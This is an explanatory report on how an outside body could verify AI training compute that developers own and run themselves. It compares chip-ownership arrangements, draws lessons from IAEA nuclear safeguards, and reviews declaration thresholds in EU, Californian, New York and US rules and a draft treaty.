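# Verifying the AI training compute that developers build and run themselves

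## What self-developed compute is and why supplier checks miss it

Self-developed compute is computing power that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer owns and runs itself, on chips that it buys, designs or gets from factories in its own country. It is hard to oversee because the usual checks on AI computing rely on suppliers, either exporters who need a licence to ship chips or cloud companies that rent them out and can ask who their customers are. A developer with its own data centre doesn't rent from a cloud company, so that check misses it. If governments ever agree to limit or track the largest training runs, an outside body will have to check such developers directly. Research on how to do that is only a few years old and borrows heavily from nuclear inspection. Much of the proposed equipment does not exist yet.

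### Chips, operations and clusters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, which mostly involves multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia leads. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

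Training creates an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) over weeks or months until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of verification research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects powerful AI to be catastrophic under present conditions. Some newer chips suit only inference and would probably train models badly, but MIRI warns that a determined state might use them for training anyway. Regulating training alone therefore requires checking any developer's claim that it uses its chips only for inference.

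A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers wire thousands of chips into a cluster to work on one job together. They house one or more clusters in a data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are, as a rule of thumb, within 10 km of each other.

A chip runs below its advertised speed on real work because it waits for data from memory or for other chips to finish their part, and sometimes it breaks. A workload's utilisation is the fraction of peak speed it achieves. An operator could hide a training run by reporting lower utilisation on its permitted work than it actually achieved and using the spare capacity for the hidden run.

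### Four ways of holding the chips

Supplier-based checks draw on export licences, customer checks and vendor records. An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a particular foreign buyer. In a customer check, a cloud company asks who is renting its chips and what for. Vendor records are the seller's invoices, serial numbers and delivery addresses. When developers build and run their own compute, how much of this information is available depends on who owns the site and where the chips come from.

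| Arrangement | Current example | Export licence | Customer check | Vendor records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI owns it, Anthropic uses it) | Covers delivery to the owner, if the chips are exported | Yes | Yes, but they name the owner and not the tenant |
| Own site, bought chips | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Only if the buyer's site is abroad | None | Yes, up to delivery |
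| Own site, self-designed chips | Google's TPUs | Only for chips that go to sites abroad | None | Only those of the contract manufacturers |
| Chips designed and made in one country | Z.ai's 1-gigawatt site in China | None on the chips; some on imported machines and memory | None at the developer's own site | Yes, but a domestic company holds them |

Supplier checks work best at a site like Colossus 1. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns it, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as the user. The owner of such a site can establish who its tenant is, who owns the tenant and who pays the bills. It also meters how many chips the tenant rents and for how long, so the use of thousands of chips for several months would be hard to conceal from it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring cloud providers to report violations on their machines.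 A report would implicate the tenant, while failure to report a violation would suggest that the provider was complicit.

Even so, customer checks have many gaps. A customer can rent through a shell company, or buy time from a reseller so that the cloud company sees only the reseller's name. It can also split a run across several providers, each of which sees a modest order. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about covert runs that combine groups of perhaps 5,000 chips. The provider can count chips and hours, but it does not normally read its customers' code or data, and customers pay partly for that privacy. It also earns money from the customers it is supposed to check. Export licences fill few of these gaps, because they govern where chips go, and a foreign customer can use chips remotely. These are all reasons to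 improve customer checks, but such checks can't work at a developer's own site, because the company would be checking itself.

It is hard to say how much of the world's computing supplier checks miss. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and reports that many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on these companies. Customer checks could cover those developers. But Google and Meta also train large models of their own, so some of the 71% is compute that the owners use themselves. The dataset behind the estimate, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, doesn't show how much, because it tracks ownership and not use.

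Colossus 2, in Tennessee, shows how few supplier checks remain when a developer buys its own chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second in the world in November, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceXAI also owns this site, so it is its own compute provider for whatever share it uses on its own models. An American buyer taking delivery in Tennessee doesn't need an American export licence either. That leaves the vendor's records, and little of their detail is public. To work out who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, then relies on analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. A verifier with a legal right to the invoices could learn how many chips of which model went to which address, but not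 whether the owner later moved or resold them, or what it ran on them.

Google gets most of its AI compute from TPUs, chips it designs itself. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, with about three quarters of that share coming from TPUs. The companies that manufacture TPUs for Google know how many they delivered, but they have a client to protect, and a verifier would need some power over them to see their books. A chip's rated speed also comes initially from its designer. This is a small worry for TPUs because other developers use them as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) counts about 125,600 of the latest generation at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site. If a chip never left its designer's buildings, a verifier would have to measure its speed independently.

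Supplier checks lose most of their effectiveness when one country both designs and makes the chips. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, completed a 1-gigawatt data centre that runs entirely on Chinese-made chips and had begun partial operation, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI's stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese-chip-powered data center*. This account relies on a single Bloomberg report and deserves some caution. Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2*, which uses the same report, says at least 10,000 chips were in place. Ten thousand chips would need only a few per cent of a gigawatt, so if the true number is close to that, the site was still mostly empty.

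An export control pushed Z.ai in this direction. The US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, which, as Xataka explains, bars it from legally buying Nvidia's chips. As a result, no American licence file or invoice describes what Z.ai built instead. Whoever supplied the chips (Xataka's guess is Huawei) will have sales records, but that supplier answers to the same government as Z.ai. If that government is itself under suspicion, the supplier's records can't serve as an independent check. At Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, there isn't even a chip sale to record, since Huawei both designs and owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) had to estimate the size of the site from satellite images, its cooling equipment, company disclosures and similar evidence.

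Foreign suppliers still have some leverage earlier in the supply chain, over chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of this memory is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Shortages of machines or memory limit how many chips a country can make, but they don't help anyone determine where a finished chip went or what it is computing.

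### What verification adds

Scher and Thiergart describe verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. People use the related terms "reporting" and "auditing" loosely. Reporting means that the operator declares its chips, sites and workloads, and somebody still has to check the declaration. Auditing means examining an organisation's records and procedures against a standard, typically with its consent and from documents it provides. An audit can help a verifier a good deal, but an auditor who works from one site's records will not learn of a second site that those records omit.

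Governments turn to enforcement once they believe a violation has happened. The nuclear system separates enforcement from verification. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors establish the facts, and the agency refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues note that the two could be harder to separate with AI chips, because tamper-proof hardware that blocked forbidden work would do both at once.

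Nobody should expect certainty from verification. In its nuclear safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) claims to offer credible rather than absolute assurance, and it relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from cheating.

A verifier must check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the operator had to declare. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards. In 1993, the IAEA set out to get better at checking completeness as well as correctness, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in states whose agreements already covered all their peaceful nuclear work. Baker and colleagues apply the distinction to AI and divide each check in two. To check correctness, the verifier asks whether the operator really did the training or inference it declared, and then whether that work obeys the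 rules, since an operator can honestly declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices. To check completeness, the verifier looks for undeclared work on declared clusters and for clusters that the operator never declared.

A rational violator will choose the method of evasion that is least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier would catch 90% of false workload declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters. The violator would hide a cluster, so the verifier's real chance of catching the violation is close to 20%, however good the other checks are. Baker and colleagues use this weak-link reasoning to judge whole inspection schemes. They also note that a violator could combine a little unexplained work at a known site with a small hidden cluster, each too small to attract attention. They therefore propose setting the limit for each check below the total that the rules aim to prevent,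 for example at half of it.

The loss of an outside supplier most weakens checks on whether a declaration is complete. A verifier can compare a declaration of rented chips with the cloud company's customer list, which the developer didn't write. But with self-developed compute, the operator may have written both the declaration and every record supporting it.

### An example site

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains its own models at a site it owns. The site holds 100,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second). The chips run at an assumed 40% utilisation, chosen as a round figure.

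Each of these chips is roughly as fast as an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The H100 is also a common unit for comparing computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capacity of the leading data centres in mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The example site would have been among the largest in the world then. Today it is mid-sized, slightly larger than Horinger, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents. It is a tenth the size of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, which passed a million in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Abilene has 302,400 chips, each worth more than three H100s, so a chip count is of little use unless the operator also declares the chip model.

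The operator of the example site could mislead a verifier in different ways. It could declare the right number of chips but describe a forbidden training run as inference. It could run 110,000 chips and declare only 100,000. Or it could describe the site accurately, including every serial number, while running another 20,000 chips in a converted warehouse 300 km away.

To address these possibilities, the verifier first needs a rule on what the operator must declare. It then has to count the chips, confirm where they are and search for undeclared sites. For the chips it knows about, it compares the computing they could have done with the work the operator declared, tests whether that work is what ran, and sends inspectors to the site. Then it has to draw a conclusion from the evidence. Some of these tasks can run in parallel, but the verifier must find chips before it can account for their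 use.

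## How nuclear safeguards came to cover home-built facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which are accounting rules, measurements and inspections, to confirm that nuclear material isn't going into weapons. In the 1960s, safeguards mostly covered goods that one country supplied to another, so a state could keep inspectors out of a reactor it had built itself. The agency widened its reach in steps through three documents, INFCIRC/66, INFCIRC/153 and INFCIRC/540 (INFCIRC stands for "information circular"), each of which suggests a rule for AI chips.

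### Following the supplied item

The IAEA began with a limited safeguards system in 1961 and extended it to large reactors in 1964. It added plants that separate plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and plants that make fuel in 1968. Under the final form of INFCIRC/66, *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), safeguards apply only if the agency supplied material or equipment through its own project, a supplier and a recipient asked it to police a deal between them, or a state volunteered some of its own activities.

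Safeguards then extend from the supplied item to anything used with it or produced by it. Suppose a country imports a reactor under safeguards and fuels it with uranium from its own mines. The safeguards now cover that uranium and the plutonium that forms in it. If the country then builds a second reactor to its own design and fuels it with fresh uranium from the same mines, the agency has no right to safeguard the reactor or the fuel unless the country volunteers them.

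The equivalent rule for compute would cover supplied chips. A seller, or the government of the exporting country, would release chips only to buyers who accept inspections for as long as the chips run. This goes further than an ordinary export licence. Under the spreading principle, if a foreign company sold chipmaking machines on the same terms, inspectors could also claim access to every chip made with them, including chips designed by a domestic company. That is the closest this rule comes to covering a site like Z.ai's. But the supplier has to set the terms at the time of sale, so the rule would not cover chips from machines already sold without them, or from machines that a country learns to make itself.

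### India's two lists

An item-based system can leave a country's home-built facilities uninspected, as it did in India. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so it never had to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to open the civilian ones to the IAEA, in return for nuclear trade. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2006), the separation plan of March 2006 put 14 of 22 power reactors under safeguards, eight of them for the first time, and covered about 65% of India's nuclear energy output. The other eight reactors, which India had built itself, stayed outside safeguards.

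India also controls how the list grows. The IAEA based its negotiation of the agreement on its guidance for INFCIRC/66-type agreements, according to the agency's cover note, a copy of which the Assam Times published. At India's request, the draft was an "umbrella agreement" that could cover further facilities when India notified the agency of them. The agreement entered into force on 11 May 2009, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). The list has grown since, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes regular updates to it.

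Deciding what counted as civilian was difficult. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) explained that the weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power and remained "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". AI computing is at least as mixed. A cluster can train a commercial model one month and a military one the next on the same chips. If a government could exempt any data centre it called military, it could use those data centres for every training run it wanted to hide.

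The 65% figure can also be misleading. According to the Congressional Research Service, American nonproliferation experts think a separation plan's credibility depends on which types of facility it covers as well as how many. According to the plan's text in Outlook India, India preferred to count reactors and generating capacity together, and expected the covered share of capacity to rise as it added reactors through international cooperation. But that share can rise without any home-built reactor coming under inspection. Suppose the operator of the example site puts 65,000 of its chips under inspection and keeps 35,000 out. If it then buys another 100,000 chips and accepts inspection of all of them, coverage rises from 65% to 82.5%, but the same 35,000 chips remain uninspected. That is seven times the size of the 5,000-chip groups that worried Scher and Thiergart. A verifier should therefore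 care more about the amount of uninspected computing than about the percentage covered.

### Everything in the country, whatever its origin

The NPT requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept much broader safeguards. Their agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. These "comprehensive" agreements apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which in practice means uranium, plutonium and thorium. The agency keeps a single inventory of this material for the whole country, "irrespective of its origin", so home-mined uranium in a home-built reactor counts in the same way as imported fuel.

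The state first reports all the nuclear material it holds. It then keeps its own accounts, which the agency checks with independent measurements. Full accounting begins only once material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so inspectors don't have to track ore. A state can also ask to exempt small amounts.

The corresponding rule for compute would require the operator or its government to declare every AI chip above some minimum, whether it came from Nvidia, Google's own designers or a Chinese factory. Accounting could begin with the finished chip, just as the nuclear system leaves out ore. At least on paper, this rule would close the gap that India's agreement left open.

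One part of INFCIRC/153 would work badly for chips. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons during that time and must tell the agency the total quantity and composition, but the agency gets no classified information about the activity. A similar clause for chips would let a government declare, say, 50,000 processors in a defence data centre and then refuse all questions about what they compute. The verifier would know how many chips it couldn't check, which is more than it would know under an agreement like India's, but it couldn't rule out a forbidden training run on them.

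### What Iraq hid

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement required it to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, but it ran a secret weapons programme. The IAEA cites the discovery of that programme, along with later events in North Korea, as proof that safeguards also have to look for undeclared material and activities.

Iraq's safeguards agreement covered the nuclear material it hid, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) didn't search for material outside declared facilities. For two decades the agency had assessed countries one facility at a time, and its routine inspectors saw only agreed points in declared facilities and the accompanying records. If a state's information seemed inadequate, the agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but only after it had reason to doubt the state and had consulted it. If the state still refused, the agency's board could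 demand access as "essential and urgent". These powers are of little use to inspectors who don't know where to look, and Iraq's programme came to light only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

The same thing could happen with the example site. Inspectors visit every few months, read the serial numbers and always find exactly the 100,000 chips that the operator declared. Meanwhile, the converted warehouse 300 km away runs its 20,000 chips undetected, because nothing at the declared site reveals it. A duty to declare all chips makes the warehouse illegal but doesn't help anyone find it.

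### More information and more doors

In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which states sign in addition to their existing safeguards agreements. It gives the agency more information to compare and more places to visit (text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

States that accept the Protocol describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. They report their general plans for the next ten years, the scale of work at plants that make certain nuclear equipment, and fuel-cycle research, even if it involves no nuclear material. They also report exports of specified equipment, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them. If the agency suspects that a building outside a site is connected with the work inside, it can ask what the building is used for.

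Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at locations the state never declared, since nuclear work can leave traces on surfaces and in soil. To protect commercial secrets, the state can restrict what inspectors see. It also normally gets a chance to explain an inconsistency before they ask for access. If it can't let them into an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way.

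Even with these powers, the IAEA takes a long time to conclude that a country is hiding nothing. At the end of 2019, 131 countries had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in operation. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 69 of them. It was still evaluating the other 62, which were not necessarily under suspicion.

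Inspectors also depend on outsiders for leads. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the IAEA inspected afterwards. Iran had a comprehensive agreement at the time but no Protocol. The paper also describes how defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was banned by a treaty that had no inspection system.

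The third rule for compute is therefore to look for undeclared chips and sites. States would declare chip factories, makers of servers and large cooling systems, chip exports and planned data centres, and the verifier would look for inconsistencies. It would also need the right to visit suspicious undeclared buildings. Export reports would help least with domestic chips, because a chip that never crosses a border leaves no foreign report to compare with the domestic one. When one country sells chips to another, both can report the sale, so a missing report is easy to notice.

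### The rules applied to four kinds of owner

| Arrangement | Cover supplied chips | Cover all chips | Look for undeclared chips and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | Yes, if the supplier set inspection terms; the cloud company owes access | Yes; the tenant's work needs a separate declaration | Tenant bills and vendor records can expose missing capacity |
| Own site, bought chips | Yes, on the same terms | Yes | Vendor records show deliveries, so the search is for chips that moved afterwards |
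| Own site, self-designed chips | Only if the manufacturer or its government set terms | Yes | Manufacturers' output figures give a total to compare with |
| Chips designed and made in one country | No, unless terms on imported machines or memory extend to the chips | Yes, if the state declares honestly | Essential, and hardest here, because every sales record is domestic |

The supplied-chips column overstates what a supplied-chips rule would cover under present politics. INFCIRC/66 mainly deals with transfers between countries, and American companies design the chips in the two largest American-owned arrangements. Taiwan, where most of those chips are manufactured, could in principle demand inspections of American data centres as a condition of supply, but it seems unlikely to do so while it depends on the United States for its defence. The rule would more likely bind those who buy chips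 from the United States and its partners, while the largest American developers would take part only voluntarily.

Covering all chips treats the four arrangements alike, which is its main advantage for self-developed compute. But it depends on an honest declaration, and the incentive to lie is greatest where no foreign supplier can contradict the declaration.

### Where chips differ from uranium

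Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. They come in whole units, and a factory can give each one a serial number. Uranium and plutonium also come as powders, gases and solutions, which inspectors have to measure with some error. Advanced AI chips come from only a few factories, so there are few places where a count has to start. However, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. A chip, by contrast, emits nothing distinctive when it is switched off, and when it runs it gives off heat like any other computer.

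Nuclear technology and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, but this is a bigger problem for verifying chips. Fuel for most power reactors would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, and inspectors can measure how enriched it is. Most AI chips can do permitted and forbidden work equally well, so a verifier learns less about compliance from an accurate count of chips than from one of nuclear material.

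One difference from the nuclear case is that people can copy a chip's design as a computer file. For now, this doesn't rule out similar safeguards, because a stolen design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. The difference matters more as more countries build such factories, since each one is another place to watch.

Plutonium stays usable in weapons for far longer than any treaty is likely to last, so material that a state leaves out of its first declaration remains a danger. Operators replace AI chips within years, and a hidden stock loses value compared with newer hardware, but the verifier has to track a constant flow of deliveries and disposals. It also has to keep revising its limits. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for one bomb, rests on physics that doesn't change much. Baker notes that the computing needed for dangerous AI could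 fall as algorithms improve, so a limit on training runs would ideally change with it. Some old chips could then become useful again for a forbidden run.

The most damaging difference from nuclear safeguards is that AI training produces software. Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards follow plutonium out of the reactor that made it, and inspectors can weigh it and seal it in a container. A trained model's weights are a file that the operator can copy to another country before an inspector arrives, leaving no single object to find. The verifier would therefore do best to catch a forbidden run while it is still going. After the run ends, the verifier can still try to restrict the chips that run the finished model, but running a model for a few users takes far less hardware than training it.

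Comprehensive agreements bind states that have given up nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five states as having them, including the United States and China, and the foreword to the Additional Protocol lets each of the five choose which measures to accept. The United States and China also lead in AI, so the IAEA's strongest system has never fully applied to the states that an AI agreement would most need to cover. The US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties, under which the two sides inspected each other's nuclear weapons sites, are better precedents for these two states.

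### How much confidence the precedent gives

Baker, who later led the 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, studied nuclear nonproliferation, those arms treaties and nuclear test bans. He found that the strongest widely used verification system in each area had no known major failures. For nonproliferation, that system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. Weaker earlier systems did fail, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

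This is encouraging, but by Baker's count it rests on at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strong systems. If there were three, a system that caught only half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. Any violation that nobody found would also be missing from the record.

Baker considers only the training of AI models on large numbers of specialised chips with built-in verification mechanisms. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than that of nuclear nonproliferation inspections. But someone would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would also have to set up a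 limited verification system early, with legal powers that they could extend quickly.

The history of safeguards supports starting small, since all the strongest nuclear systems that Baker studied replaced weaker ones. But progress can be slow. The IAEA took 36 years to get from its first safeguards to the Additional Protocol, which followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. AI hardware would go through many generations in that time. India's agreement also shows that a state may remain under the weaker form. Baker's advice to include from the start the power to expand is therefore more useful than the lesson that weak systems came first.

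*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, assesses whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states could work for AI. The agency takes what a state reports, what IAEA inspectors collect, and other information such as news, trade data and reports from other governments, and checks them against each other. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with all of these sources, which is harder than keeping one set of records consistent.

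Krawec rates a shared database of public information as the most feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail. Twice a day, the IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts confirm or discard the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. Epoch AI has already done this kind of work in estimating the size of Huawei's Horinger site. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium feasibility rating because companies have to agree to it.

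She gives a low rating to full hardware inventories for each data centre, though they would do more than any other tool to cover home-built compute. Inventories are technically straightforward, but they need a central body with the authority to demand them, and none exists. Until one does, a public database could reveal a large new building, but there would be no official declaration to compare it with.

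## Deciding what must be declared

A duty to declare needs a measurable threshold above which an operator has to report. Rule-makers could base the threshold on the size of a training run, the speed of a cluster, the number of chips or the power supply of a site. The choice matters a lot when developers build and run their own compute, because they may be the only ones who can measure some of these quantities.

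### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run (FLOP) | The activity that the rules limit, on owned or rented chips | Runs that the operator hides, splits up or describes as inference | The operator directly; a verifier has to reconstruct the figure |
| Speed of a cluster (FLOP/s) | Capacity for a large run, before the run starts | Capacity spread over several sites | Inspectors who know the chip models and their true speed |
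| Number of chips | Stocks in any building, including chips that are switched off | Differences in speed between chip models | Inspectors, with the help of manufacturers' output figures |
| Site power (megawatts) | Large sites, whoever made the chips | Small sites, and what the electricity is for | Utilities, grid operators and analysts of satellite images |

At 40% utilisation, the example site performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It would pass the European legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under three days and the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the operator only had to report a run after crossing the threshold, the verifier would get very little warning. Developers plan large runs long in advance, so a rule can require them to give notice beforehand, but the verifier then depends on what the operator says about its plans.

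If the trigger is based on cluster speed, the operator must declare its capacity whether or not it is training anything. The rule has to specify which kind of arithmetic counts, because many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. It also has to define when separate machines form one cluster. The example site's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold the US government set in 2023, so removing a single chip would take the site below it.

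A trigger based on the number of chips works best if it counts them in H100-equivalents. It then accounts for their speed and can still cover chips that are in storage or aren't connected to each other.

Power is the only one of the four that outsiders can estimate without the operator's help. Suppose each chip in the example, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The declared site then needs 140 megawatts and the hidden warehouse 28, so a 100-megawatt trigger would miss the warehouse. The trigger would also need regular revision, because newer chips do more work per watt. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that estimating FLOP from a site's energy use is imprecise and may reveal only large violations. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 set a power trigger at 500 kilowatts of computing equipment,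 low enough to cover a site with a few hundred AI chips. But the directive is meant to save energy, and it exempts data centres that serve only defence.

### What governments have required

The EU's AI Act bases the duty to declare on the size of the training run. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission reasons in its guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that developers can tell beforehand whether a model will meet the condition because they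 allocate computing power well in advance.

This duty falls on the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duty doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so the Act treats SpaceXAI at its own site the same as a developer renting space at someone else's. The Act doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps off the EU market and doesn't use to serve or affect people there.

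Another gap concerns companies that continue training someone else's model. In the Commission's view, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that originally took 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties, although the same amount would bring a new model to the notification threshold.

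The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows that this year's amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these duties. Providers must keep records of the compute and energy they used and hand them over on request. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety and security and the other covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Checking compute figures therefore does not seem to have been a priority. The office can fine companies for false answers and can evaluate a model itself, though its evaluation unit has only 36 staff,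 according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model that its provider has not notified, but it must first find out that the model exists.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the main obligations are to publish a framework for managing risks, disclose more about how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. A developer doesn't have to tell the state how many chips it has or where they are.

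New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, ownership. The department can make further rules under the Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that authority as broad. For now, a verifier could use the statement to identify the developer but not to learn anything about its hardware.

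The US federal government came closer to asking for a declaration of hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster would also have had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at over 100 gigabits per second and could reach 10^20 operations per second. A developer with its own site would have reported both the model and the cluster.

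In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly and raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It would have relied on companies' written answers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule. The European and Californian laws, and New York's from January, apply to developers regardless of who owns the hardware, but none of the three requires them to declare their chips or sites.

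### The limits in a draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose much stricter limits in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They accept that there is no political will for it at present, and they call their numbers best guesses.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer has to report the run before it starts, hand over the code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. For models that already exist when the agreement begins, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

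Alongside these rules on training runs, the draft requires any cluster of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have connections above 25 gigabits per second in total, or work on a job together. Within 120 days, each country must submit a register of these clusters that lists the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft also forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rule.

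Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these are free to download, so an agreement can't realistically stop people using them, but the stricter limit on further training could prevent large improvements.

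The cluster limit is based on how long a training run would take. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find.

This reasoning works well for new models but less well for existing ones. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. A group of chips too small to require registration could therefore be used to break the draft's ban on further training in that time, and the rule for declaring hardware wouldn't reveal it.

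At the example site, however, almost everything would need approval, because the site would reach 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes and 10^24 in seven hours.

### How much hidden compute matters, and how soon

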